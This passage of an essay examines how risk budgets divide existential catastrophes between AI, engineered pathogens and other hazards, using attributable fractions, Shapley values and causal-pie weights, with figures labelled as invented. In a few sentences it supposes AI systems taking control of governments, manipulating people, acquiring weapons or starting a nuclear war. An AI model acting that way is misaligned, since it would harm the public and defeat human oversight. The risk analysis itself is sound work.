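The 65 percent is the probability that AI was necessary for a catastrophe, for someone who knows only that one of the 1,000 catastrophes occurred. It is not a share of any single catastrophe, since AI either was necessary for it or wasn't. The net figure of 57 percent can't be read as this kind of probability, because it subtracts 80 centuries in which there was no catastrophe, and they have no bearing on whether AI was necessary for one that did happen.

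A single probability can also represent very different beliefs. One forecaster might think advanced AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe however well we understand it, because so much depends on chance. Another might think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI can't be controlled, and that catastrophe is nearly certain if it can't and very unlikely if it can. Both would write down 10 percent, but research that settled whether AI could be controlled would move the second forecaster's estimate to nearly 0 or nearly 100 percent, while it could leave the first's almost unchanged.

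Forecasters also disagree widely about the size of the risk, even for disasters much smaller than extinction. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers about an outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. Two people at the ends of that range could both attribute 80 percent of the risk to AI and still differ by a factor of 200 on the total risk.

Forecasters also need to know how AI is removed. If they learn only that AI stopped improving in 2030, they might infer that a war or an economic collapse stopped it, and those events carry risks of their own. A better question would specify the cause, such as an international agreement to stop development, and ask forecasters to hold other conditions fixed as far as they can.

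Removing one hazard also gives the others more time to strike. Ord explains in *The Precipice* that the total risk depends on how the separate risks are related. For example, two hazards might have risks of 10 and 20 percent per century. If they never strike in the same century, the total is 30 percent. If the smaller one strikes only in centuries when the larger one would too, the total is 20 percent, and removing the smaller one does not lower it. If they are independent, the total is 28 percent, because both would strike in 2 percent of centuries.

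When the two hazards are independent, removing the smaller one lowers the total by 8 percentage points and removing the larger one lowers it by 18. The attributable fractions are 29 and 64 percent, which add up to 93 percent. The missing 7 percent comes from the centuries in which both hazards would strike, because removing just one of them would not prevent a catastrophe in those centuries.

Ord also points out that reducing risk can bring increasing returns. Removing the 10 percent hazard lowers the total risk by only 8 percentage points while the other hazard remains, but by 10 points once the other is gone. The difference can be very large at higher levels of risk. Independent hazards of 10 and 90 percent give a total risk of 91 percent. Removing the smaller one lowers the total to 90 percent, while removing the larger one lowers it to 10 percent.

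The effect is modest for Ord's table. Dividing his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI by his total of 1 in 6 gives AI a 60 percent share. But if that risk is independent of the others, removing it would lower the total from 16.7 to about 7.4 percent, an attributable fraction of 56 percent. This figure assumes that the risk from pandemics and war would be the same in a world without unaligned AI, although AI may well make both more likely.

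## Dividing jointly caused deaths into shares that add to 100 percent

Attributable fractions overlap because researchers calculate each one as if every other factor were still in place. If they instead imagine removing the factors one after another, they count each prevented case only once, and the fractions add up to the share of cases that removing all the factors would prevent. The further reduction at each step is a sequential attributable fraction, an idea the statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced in 1995.

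If all 400 joint catastrophes in the running example needed both AI and the pathogen, as before, removing AI first prevents 700 of the 1,000 catastrophes, or 70 percent. Removing pathogens next prevents only the 100 laboratory accidents, or 10 percent, because removing AI has already prevented the joint catastrophes. Removing pathogens first gives them a share of 50 percent and AI 30 percent. The two shares add up to 80 percent in either order, and other causes account for the remaining 20 percent.

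In general, let *F*(*S*) be the fraction of cases that would disappear if someone removed every factor in the set *S*. The sequential fraction for a factor *k*, after the factors in *S* have gone, is

*F*(*S* and *k*) − *F*(*S*).

Adding up the steps cancels every term except the fraction of deaths that removing all the factors together would prevent. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) point out in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that the total is therefore the same whatever order the factors are removed in, by definition rather than by assumption.

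The figure for a single factor can still change a great deal. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an example from a French study of 200 people with oesophageal cancer and 775 without it. The two exposures are drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day and smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day.

| Order of removal | Alcohol | Tobacco | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol first | 70.9% | 15.3% | 86.2% |
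| Tobacco first | 53.8% | 32.4% | 86.2% |
| Average | 62.4% | 23.9% | 86.2% |

*Unadjusted estimates. The averages don't quite add up because of rounding.*

A health agency that had already eliminated heavy drinking could expect a campaign against heavy smoking to prevent another 15.3 percent of the original cases, not 32.4 percent. This sequential figure is the right one for an agency that knows which habit it will target first.

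Removing one factor can also change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Ferguson and colleagues note that most earlier calculations of sequential fractions ignored this. The invented table avoids the problem only because it stipulates what would happen in every run. In a real forecast, removing AI might also change how many laboratories work on dangerous pathogens.

### The average over every order

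Often the causes have no natural order. Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction is the mean of a factor's sequential fractions over every possible order. Three rows (AI, pathogens and other causes) can be ordered in six ways. AI's fraction is 70 percent in the three orders where it comes before pathogens and 30 percent in the three where it comes after, regardless of where other causes come, so its average is 50 percent. Pathogens get 30 percent and other causes get 20.

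These shares add up to 100 percent because the three rows cover every catastrophe. In studies of disease, shares usually add up to less. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, reanalysed a survey of 4,270 people in Hordaland, Norway, some of whom had a chronic cough. They attributed 35.0 percent of the coughs to smoking, 12.7 percent to whether people lived in a town or the country, and 12.5 percent to gas or dust at work. These shares total 60.2 percent, the proportion of coughs that removing all three factors would prevent.

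The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published the same calculation in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players join a group one at a time and each adds something to what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add over all joining orders. Here the players are the factors, and the earnings are the cases that removing them would prevent. With *n* factors, factor *k* gets

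Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*F*(*S* and *k*) − *F*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of factors that leaves out *k*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two factors that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing. If the cases are split into groups, such as catastrophes before and after 2050, the cases assigned to each factor in the separate groups must add up to the cases assigned to it overall. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox derived the same rule from three conditions in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2021) recount in *Mathematical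 indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality* that Eide and Gefeller built on his results.

The four conditions determine how to divide the joint catastrophes. The condition about groups means that one can divide each catastrophe separately. In a joint catastrophe, removing AI makes the same difference as removing the pathogen, so they get equal shares, while removing nuclear war makes no difference, so it gets nothing. The shares must add up to one catastrophe, so AI and the pathogen get half each. AI's total is 500 catastrophes, made up of the 300 it caused without a pathogen and half of the 400 joint ones.

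Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano apply equal splitting directly to death records. They count each death as one and divide it equally among the conditions the person had. In their example, six people die. Three had diabetes, three had high blood pressure and four had bronchitis (some had more than one, and one person had none). Diabetes and bronchitis each get 1.83 deaths, and high blood pressure gets 1.33. Diabetes gets as many as bronchitis, despite appearing in fewer deaths, because one person had diabetes alone. They defend the equal split by arguing that investigators often can't tell which condition mattered most.

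That is a reason to split equally when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that the causes were equal. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, find that the game-theory rule gives the same answer as dividing each interaction by equal weights. They conclude that the real problem is choosing the weights, and they discuss weights proportional to each factor's separate risk. In the invented table, AI causes 300 catastrophes without a pathogen and pathogens cause 100 without AI. Splitting the joint catastrophes in the same three-to-one ratio would raise AI's share to 60 percent and cut the pathogen share to 20. But a factor that causes more catastrophes alone doesn't necessarily contribute more to the joint ones, and proportional weights would give nothing to a factor that acts only in combination.

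Ferguson and colleagues suggest giving more weight to plausible orders, since some risk factors are easier to remove than others. If we guessed that a government was three times as likely to deal with engineered pathogens before AI as after it, AI and pathogens would each have a weighted average of 40 percent, and AI's 20-point lead would disappear.

The shares also change when some catastrophes have back-up causes, such as other weapons an AI system could have used. In that version of the example, AI's share is 65 percent if it is removed first and 42 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 53.5. Pathogens get 38 percent if removed first and 15 percent if removed second, for an average of 26.5, and other causes stay at 20 percent. AI's share rises from 50 to 53.5 percent even though removing AI now prevents fewer catastrophes than before. AI gets full credit for the 120 attacks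 in which another weapon would have worked, because removing the pathogen wouldn't have prevented them. This adds more to AI's share than it loses by no longer getting half the credit for the 50 human attacks that would have succeeded without it. Equal splitting by presence, as in the death records, would still give AI 50 percent.

Averaging over many factors requires a lot of information. Ord's table has nine rows, so a forecaster would have to estimate the risk in 512 worlds, one for each combination of hazards removed. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that an exact calculation for 25 genetic variants would take a desktop computer just over three years, and recommend sampling about 1,000 orders of removal instead. Sampling saves computing time, but a forecaster would still have to estimate the risk in each sampled world.

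### Giving joint effects their own rows

Another way to reach 100 percent is to leave the joint cases undivided and give each combination its own row. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, call the resulting figures causal-pie weights. A causal pie is a set of component causes that together are enough to produce the disease. In the invented table, the weights are 30 percent for AI without a pathogen, 10 percent for a pathogen without AI, 40 percent for the two together, and 20 percent for other causes.

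Lee and Wu use data on Taiwanese men to divide deaths from oral cancer between smoking and chewing betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. They attribute 19.7 percent of the deaths to smoking without betel, 18.5 percent to betel without smoking, 27.1 percent to the combination and 34.7 percent to everything else. A policymaker can still add 18.5 and 27.1 to find that a successful campaign against betel would prevent 45.6 percent of the deaths.

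Their other example uses the Global Burden of Disease study's fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer. Smoking accounts for 39.1 percent, alcohol for 31.8, a diet low in fruit for 19.0, high body weight for 18.6 and chewing tobacco for 7.3. These add up to 115.8 percent. Lee and Wu object that this leaves no room for other causes, but that follows only if one reads the fractions as shares of a fixed total, which Krieger warns against.

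To find the deaths that needed smoking but none of the other four factors, they multiply smoking's fraction by the proportion that each of the others leaves behind:

0.391 × 0.682 × 0.814 × 0.810 × 0.927 = 0.163.

They do the same for every other combination.

| Factors the death needed | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Smoking only | 16.3% |
| Alcohol only | 11.9% |
| Diet low in fruit only | 6.0% |
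| High body weight only | 5.8% |
| Chewing tobacco only | 2.0% |
| Two or more of the five | 32.7% |
| None of the five | 25.4% |

The single-factor rows add up to 41.9 percent before rounding. The five original fractions are the only data behind the table's figures for how often these causes act together, and the rest comes from six assumptions.

Lee and Wu assume that none of the factors ever prevents the disease, and that a given causal pie is completed at the same rate in everyone with the relevant exposures. They also assume that two pies can't be completed in the same person at the same moment, and that exposures and disease rates in the population stay constant. The shortcut for oesophageal cancer also assumes that risks multiply and that exposures are independent, as the Global Burden of Disease study's combination formula does. Lee and Wu acknowledge that all six assumptions are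 difficult to check. At least the independence assumption looks doubtful here, since Plass and colleagues found that Europeans who smoke are much more likely to drink as well. The betel calculation doesn't need the last two assumptions because it uses measured rates for people with each combination of exposures.

Even with perfect data, a table with a separate row for each combination of factors soon becomes unwieldy. Five factors need 32 rows, and Ord's nine would need 512. Such a table also doesn't give the single share for AI that many readers want. Lee and Wu leave for further study how to divide an interaction's weight among its factors. Dividing each interaction in the cancer table equally would give smoking a total of about 26.6 percent, compared with its attributable fraction of 39.1 percent, but would add no knowledge of how the cancers arose.

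### Whether a joint effect has parts

Some philosophers and biologists think that jointly caused effects can't be divided into shares. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued this in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. In the invented table, the 300 AI catastrophes without a pathogen and the 100 pathogen catastrophes without AI can be counted separately, like the bricks each man laid. The 400 joint catastrophes are like the second wall, so on this view they can't be divided between AI and pathogens.

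Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a population among their sources. Geneticists had used it to say how much of a trait was due to genes and how much to the environment. He argued that the result describes one population in one range of environments and can change when either changes. It therefore can't show how much of a particular person's height came from their genes.

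In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished more carefully between joint effects that can be divided among their causes and those that can't. When gravity and an electrical force act on a particle, physics gives the acceleration that each would produce alone, and the two combine to give the actual acceleration. But if the effect of a plant's genes depends on its soil, there may be no answer to how many centimetres the soil contributed to its height, even though one can ask whether better soil would have made it taller. A joint catastrophe is more like the plant's height, since by assumption neither AI nor the pathogen alone would have caused any of it.

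Alex Kaiserman makes a related argument about people in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021). The fallacy is supposing that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for one person leaves less for the others. Kaiserman argues that a person's responsibility depends on that person, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chemist's essential help doesn't become less responsible by recruiting a second chemist whose help is also essential, but his share under the Shapley value would fall from a half to a third.

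These objections refute anyone who claims to have discovered that AI was half the cause of a catastrophe, but they don't show that a rule for dividing deaths into shares is useless. Friends who share a taxi can divide the fare by a reasonable rule without believing that each of them physically caused part of it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) relates attribution to sharing the costs of production, where the shares must add up so that the whole bill is paid. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* uses Shapley's rule to divide the savings a group makes by coordinating its use of cooling.

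Courts that divide damages face a similar problem. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, lists dividing liability as one use of attributable fractions and argues that the right definition depends on the question. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, propose giving an exposure half of any case in which it interacted with another cause that had arisen separately. They describe the half as the probability that the exposure was involved, reasoning that nobody knows which cause was more likely to have operated. But if the two interacted, both were certainly involved, so the half makes more sense as a way to divide the damages.

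Equal treatment is a good principle for dividing a fare because the passengers are people with claims against one another. That reason doesn't carry over to a risk budget, since a virus has no such claim and giving it 90 percent of every joint catastrophe wouldn't be unfair to it. Anyone who wants the equal-shares condition for a risk budget needs a different reason, perhaps that several agencies have agreed to divide the cost of prevention and none wants to pay for the same case twice.

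### Shapley values in effective altruism

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, have had a similar argument about credit for good outcomes. They often measure someone's impact counterfactually, by how much worse things would have been without them. In *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nuño Sempere argued that this can go wrong when several people contribute. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. If either had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they achieved something. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

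Counterfactual impact can also give too much credit. Suppose two charities must each spend $10 million on a project worth $15 million, and the project fails if either one pulls out. Each can claim a benefit of $15 million for its $10 million, but together they spend $20 million. Each charity's Shapley value is only $7.5 million, less than it would spend, so by that measure neither should take part. A defender of counterfactuals can reply that, before anyone commits money, the charities should compare doing the project together with not doing it at all. If one has already spent its $10 million and can't get it back, the other should go ahead, because another $10 million will buy $15 million of benefit.

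In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit had already shown how shares can lead to bad decisions. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you count your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you will stay with the miners, and ten people will die unnecessarily. Counting all five potential rescuers lowers your Shapley share to 20, which is still more than ten.

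A more careful Shapley calculation includes the ten people and credits you with 28 of the 110 lives that the group can save by its best plan, in which you go elsewhere. But to find that plan, the group has to compare the total number of lives saved under each option, and after that it doesn't need the shares to decide.

The same applies to AI's 50 percent in the invented table. The average may be a sensible way to divide credit or costs, but a funder who used it to predict the effect of removing AI would be wrong whether AI was removed first or second.

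### Splitting the AI row

Shares also depend on how many rows the budget uses for each cause. Suppose two rows replace the AI row, one for the developers who built the system and one for the users who ran it, and that all 700 catastrophes involving AI needed both. Each then gets half of the 300 without a pathogen and a third of the 400 with one, or 28.3 percent of the total. Although the 1,000 runs are the same, AI's combined share rises from 50 percent to 56.7 percent, and the share for pathogens falls from 30 percent to 23.3 percent.

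| Rows in the budget | All AI rows | All pathogen rows | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and pathogens | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| AI split into developers and users | 56.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Pathogens split into laboratories and DNA suppliers | 43.3% | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| Both split in two | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| AI split into ten | 66.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |

*Invented figures: average attributable fractions, assuming that every part of a split row was necessary wherever the original factor was.*

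Other causes stay at 20 percent only because they never combine with AI or pathogens to cause a catastrophe. Adding rows for AI can bring its total arbitrarily close to 70 percent, the share it would have if every joint catastrophe were filed under AI. Adding rows for pathogens can lower AI's total almost to 30 percent, its share if every joint catastrophe were filed under pathogens. An agency that wanted a larger share for pathogens could list laboratories, DNA suppliers and couriers separately, and each row would be easy to defend.

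Ordinary attributable fractions don't have this problem. Adding rows for AI would raise their sum, but removing AI would still prevent 70 percent of the catastrophes, and removing pathogens would still prevent 50 percent.

The budget may also omit causes that should have their own row. Murderous intent, for example, was necessary in the 250 attacks by people using AI. Adding a row for it would assign it a third of each attack, or 8.3 percent of the total, and reduce AI's share to 45.8 percent and pathogens' to 25.8 percent. The Shapley conditions determine intent's share once it has a row, but not whether it should have one. The same is true of electricity and the postal service.

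One repair is to divide the deaths in two stages, first among fixed groups and then within each group. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's rule in this way in 1977. If AI and pathogens are the groups, AI keeps its 50 percent however many parts it has, and developers and users get 25 percent each. But someone still has to choose the groups. A lawyer might group developers with DNA suppliers, because both are companies that sold something dangerous, and users with the laboratory staff who released the virus.

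## Which convention a risk budget should borrow

On the same invented facts, AI's share of the risk is 30, 45, 50 or 70 percent, depending on how the budget treats joint catastrophes. These figures assume that AI and the pathogen were both necessary in all 400 joint catastrophes.

| Rule for joint catastrophes | AI | Pathogens | Other causes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File under the killing agent | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
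| File under what began the event, with human attacks under pathogens | 45% | 35% | 20% | 100% |
| Split equally (average attributable fraction) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| File under AI whenever AI contributed | 70% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Count under every cause | 70% | 50% | 20% | 140% |
| Count what removing each factor would prevent | 70% | 50% | 20% | 140% |

*Invented figures: shares of the 1,000 runs that end in existential catastrophe.*

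Two budgets could both give AI 70 percent but give pathogens very different shares. A budget that assigns every joint catastrophe to AI would leave pathogens with 10 percent, while one that counts the catastrophes that removing each cause would prevent would give them 50 percent.

The last two rows match only because each factor was necessary in every catastrophe it was involved in. In the version where some attackers had another weapon or enough skill of their own, AI was still involved in 70 percent of the catastrophes and pathogens in 50 percent, but removing AI would prevent 65 percent and removing pathogens would prevent 38 percent.

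### Totals, rankings and trends

No convention works well for all four uses of a risk budget: adding hazards up to a total, ranking them, deciding where the next unit of effort should go, and tracking change over time.

| Rule | Adds up | Ranking | Next unit of effort | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing agent | Yes | Favours pathogens | Right for pathogen defences, too low for AI safeguards | Misses growth in AI-assisted attacks |
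| What began the event | Yes | Depends on where human attacks go | Shows who starts attacks, not which step to block | Misses the same growth if human attacks go under pathogens |
| Equal split | Yes | Even-handed | Wrong whichever factor goes first | Shifts when someone adds or splits a row |
| AI whenever it contributed | Yes | Favours AI | Right for AI safeguards, too low for pathogen defences | Can rise just because AI use spreads |
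| Every cause | No | Even-handed | An upper limit | Can rise just because AI use spreads |
| Removal | No | Even-handed | Closest, but assumes complete removal | Also moves when a partner cause changes |

The three even-handed rules all put AI 20 points ahead of pathogens. Joint catastrophes add the same amount to both, so the gap comes entirely from the difference between the 300 catastrophes that involved AI without a pathogen and the 100 that involved a pathogen without AI. The killing-agent rule instead puts pathogens 20 points ahead, and filing everything under AI widens AI's lead to 60 points. For ranking, then, using an even-handed rule matters more than which one a budget uses.

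Trends are harder to track. Suppose better models let people carry out successful pathogen attacks in another 100 runs that would otherwise have ended safely. The killing-agent rule still assigns AI 300 catastrophes, but the total is now 1,100, so AI's share falls from 30 to 27 percent and pathogens look more dangerous, even though only the AI systems have changed. Counting by removal does better, because AI's figure rises from 700 to 800. But that figure can also fall without any AI system becoming safer, as it did when DNA suppliers checked their customers. An analyst who wants to know what changed needs to look at the individual cells of the two-way table.

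Shares also change when an unrelated hazard changes. If the 200 catastrophes from other causes fell to 100, AI's attributable fraction would rise from 70 to 78 percent, even though removing AI would still prevent 700. Absolute risks, such as 7 percent per century, are therefore better for tracking than shares.

Even then, comparing two editions of a budget doesn't isolate the effect of a policy. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new road. Comparing pollution-related illness today with illness ten years after the road opens would mix the road's effect with changes in the vehicles people drive. The right comparison is between that future year with the road and the same year without it. The effect of a law on AI safeguards should be estimated the same way, because AI systems would probably change a great deal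 between the two editions.

### The argument for filing AI under existing weapons

A sceptic could argue that a risk budget doesn't need an AI row at all:

1. Every AI catastrophe needs a killing agent, such as a virus or a nuclear blast.
2. The known killing agents already have rows.
3. A catastrophe belongs in the row of its killing agent.

It would follow that AI catastrophes belong under pathogens, nuclear war and so on, with nothing left for AI.

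Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form. Vermeer comes closest in the Scientific American article, which draws on RAND's analysis of whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. That analysis relies on something like the claim that the known killing agents include all the likely ones, but it doesn't propose classifying catastrophes by the weapon involved. In an earlier assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) treated AI as one of six hazards, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. The AI chapter has separate headings for nuclear war and pandemics, so the same event could be classified under two of the six hazards.

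The Existential Risk Observatory objects to the second premise, on the grounds that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to those three methods. A defender of RAND can fairly ask for an example of another method, but the lack of one is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody in 1900 could have named nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Ord's table has a row for unforeseen risks, and a budget could count unknown weapons there. That would keep every catastrophe out of the AI row, but it would mean conceding that existing weapons don't account for every possible catastrophe.

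An AI catastrophe might have no killing agent to classify it by, for example if an AI system took lasting control of every government. People used to death statistics can easily miss this, because every death has a physical cause.

How much this matters depends on how common such takeovers are. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives an 11.7 percent probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe, of which 5.7 points come from loss of control and 6.0 from other routes, such as nuclear wars and pandemics that AI makes worse. If all the other routes were counted under existing weapons, AI's figure would fall by about half. For catastrophes that humanity could recover from, it would fall further, from 14.3 percent to 3.3 percent. The killing-agent rule therefore seems likely to reduce AI's share more in a budget of large disasters than in one limited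 to existential catastrophes.

The first two premises, that every AI catastrophe needs a killing agent and that the known agents all have rows, are factual, so no counting convention can settle them. The conventions differ on the third, that a catastrophe belongs in the row of its killing agent. Under the international rules for underlying causes, this in effect holds for infections such as anthrax, but under the external-cause rule for injuries it does not. Multiple-cause data and attributable fractions both allow a pathogen catastrophe to count under pathogens and in other rows too. The average attributable fraction assigns only part of it to the pathogen.

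The rule is also hard to apply when there is more than one killing agent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, describes a great-power war in the 2030s in which biological and nuclear weapons kill at least 600 million people and automated weapons systems amplify the destruction. An analyst would have to choose between the biological and nuclear rows or divide the deaths between them, and neither row would show that the deaths began with a war.

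### The case for filing by killing agent

There is still a strong practical case for the killing-agent rule. Vaccines, masks and early outbreak detection work no matter who released the virus. A health ministry planning these defences needs to know how many catastrophes involve a pathogen, and the rule gives it the right number. In the invented table, the pathogen row contains 500 catastrophes, the same number that removing pathogens would prevent, and the budget still adds up to its total.

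The rule is also easier to apply than the alternatives. Scientists can often identify a virus long before anyone finds out who made it, and they may never learn how much an AI system helped. Similarly, forecasters may have a reasonable idea of how likely a deadly engineered pandemic is but very little idea whether its makers would have managed without AI.

Securing weapons can even be the best way to stop an AI system that is acting on its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints before an AI system can destroy it, one of which is giving the system access to weapons of mass destruction. If people can reliably withhold that access, securing weapons prevents AI catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this would hold back a superintelligent system, which could acquire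 resources without human help and manipulate people. The argument is more convincing for weaker systems.

But safeguards on AI have a similar advantage to vaccines, because a model that refuses to help with mass murder protects people whichever weapon the murderer had in mind. In the invented table, removing AI would prevent 700 catastrophes, but the killing-agent rule assigns AI only 300. The practical case therefore justifies putting all 500 pathogen catastrophes in the pathogen row, but it doesn't justify removing the 400 joint ones from the AI row. If each catastrophe can go in only one row, a budget can give the right prevention figure for AI or for pathogens, but not both.

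Even the pathogen figure is right only if attackers have no alternative.

### Everything AI touches

The opposite of the existing-weapons argument is that every catastrophe involving AI belongs in the AI row. Under that rule, almost all existential risk would be AI risk, because AI will soon be involved in almost everything.

Some lists of AI dangers are already organised this way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts bioterrorism with AI-designed pathogens under malicious use of AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. This works for a list of dangers, because the same entry can also appear on a list of pandemics. But in a budget that counts each catastrophe once, any risk added to the AI row has to be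 subtracted from another row.

The main objection is that this leaves too little risk in the other rows. Filing all 400 joint catastrophes under AI leaves pathogens with 10 percent. If everyone also used AI for paperwork, and any use counted, the shares for pathogens and nuclear war would both fall to zero, and a minister who read that budget might cut vaccine spending.

Hendrycks and colleagues classify AI-assisted bioterrorism as an AI risk, but their recommendations for reducing malicious use include better biosecurity, along with restricting access to the most dangerous models and holding developers liable for harm. Chin similarly attaches safeguards to each stage of a pathway to catastrophe. In both approaches, a safeguard can apply to any step in the chain, however the catastrophe is classified.

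A rule based on involvement exaggerates AI's share of the risk most when AI adds least to it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people now have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and they assume the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. Suppose AI raised the number to 33,000, and all of those people then used AI. Removing AI would cut the risk by about 9 percent, but the involvement rule would assign AI all of the risk. If AI raised the number tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, removing AI would cut the risk by 90 percent, which is close to the 100 percent the involvement rule would assign.

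A risk budget shouldn't assign a whole catastrophe to AI, or to a weapon, just because the catastrophe couldn't have happened without it. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument about human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only if people are careless, greedy or foolish, and there are other good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to devote much to studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake anyone makes with AI counts as human frailty, the claim that frailty is necessary is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do. A budget that files every catastrophe under AI has the same kind of weakness, because it no longer distinguishes one danger from another.

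A threshold for involvement would help, but it has to measure how much difference the AI made. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has published a proposal for deciding when an AI system is directly responsible for harm. It counts the human actions between the system's output and the harm, and allows more of them when the potential harm is more severe. This could keep remote contributions out of ordinary accident statistics. For human extinction, though, the proposal would presumably allow the most actions, so nearly every AI-assisted attack would count as directly caused by AI. The number of actions also doesn't show whether the AI's help mattered. A chatbot might supply the last missing fact an hour before an attack, even though the attackers could have found it in a library.

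The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), says that AI both worsens existing dangers, such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, and creates new ones. The federation's report *Converging Risks* concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". That is a good reason neither to limit AI's row to takeovers nor to attribute a pandemic solely to AI.

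### Why no share settles spending

Burden-of-disease researchers distinguish *attributable* burden from *avoidable* burden. The attributable burden of smoking is the present harm that would not exist if people had never smoked. The avoidable burden is the future harm that reducing smoking from now on could prevent. The two differ because quitting after 30 years can't undo all the damage already done.

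Rigaud and colleagues distinguish measuring the impact of an existing factor from estimating the effect of a future policy, though the methods are much the same. One air-pollution study they describe compared ten scenarios. At one extreme, fine particles fell to the lowest levels found anywhere in the country, and at the other, the yearly average fell by one microgram per cubic metre. The first is close to a measure of the whole problem, and the second is closer to something a city could do.

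Some of the harm in a risk budget is unavoidable, even though all of it lies in the future. If a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so later policies may be unable to remove some of the risk attributed to that model. A funder needs an estimate of how much harm a particular programme would prevent from now on.

Cost can then reverse the ranking. Suppose $100 million spent on AI safeguards would prevent 2 percent of the 700 catastrophes that need AI, while the same sum spent on vaccines and outbreak detection would prevent 10 percent of the 500 that need a pathogen. The safeguards prevent 14 catastrophes and the pathogen defences prevent 50. The money should go to pathogens, although AI has the larger attributable fraction. If the pathogen work had already received so much money that another $100 million would prevent only 1 percent,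 it would prevent just 5, and AI would be the better choice. (These effects are invented too.)

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' priorities did not seem to match their probabilities. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 percent for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers to reduce existential risk, they gave AI the largest share of each. Hadshar reports that AI experts also made AI their top priority, though they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent.

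The one exception came when the organisers asked participants how they would divide $50 billion if nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests they may have seen AI as underfunded at the margin, while thinking nuclear risk should get more money overall.

That is plausible, but the two questions also covered different kinds of risk. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, and superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons. They may have given more to the hazard they thought five times as likely to cause extinction. The $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they thought nuclear weapons were more dangerous. Neither explanation fully accounts for the answers, because superforecasters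 had put AI first on the $50 billion question in the survey before the tournament. The results show that nobody could have worked out these priorities from the catastrophe figures alone, but they are weaker evidence that participants were thinking about tractability or existing funding.

The two catastrophe figures can also overlap. Under the tournament's rules, a death counted as nuclear if it would not have happened without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year. A nuclear war started by an AI system would therefore count as a nuclear catastrophe, and presumably as an AI catastrophe too. But there is no sign that forecasters counted many events twice. Double counting would tend to push the sum of the separate risks above the total. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards such as asteroids add up to about 8 percent, while their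 median for the total, which was a separate question, was 9.05 percent. Other hazards could account for the difference, and medians don't have to add up.

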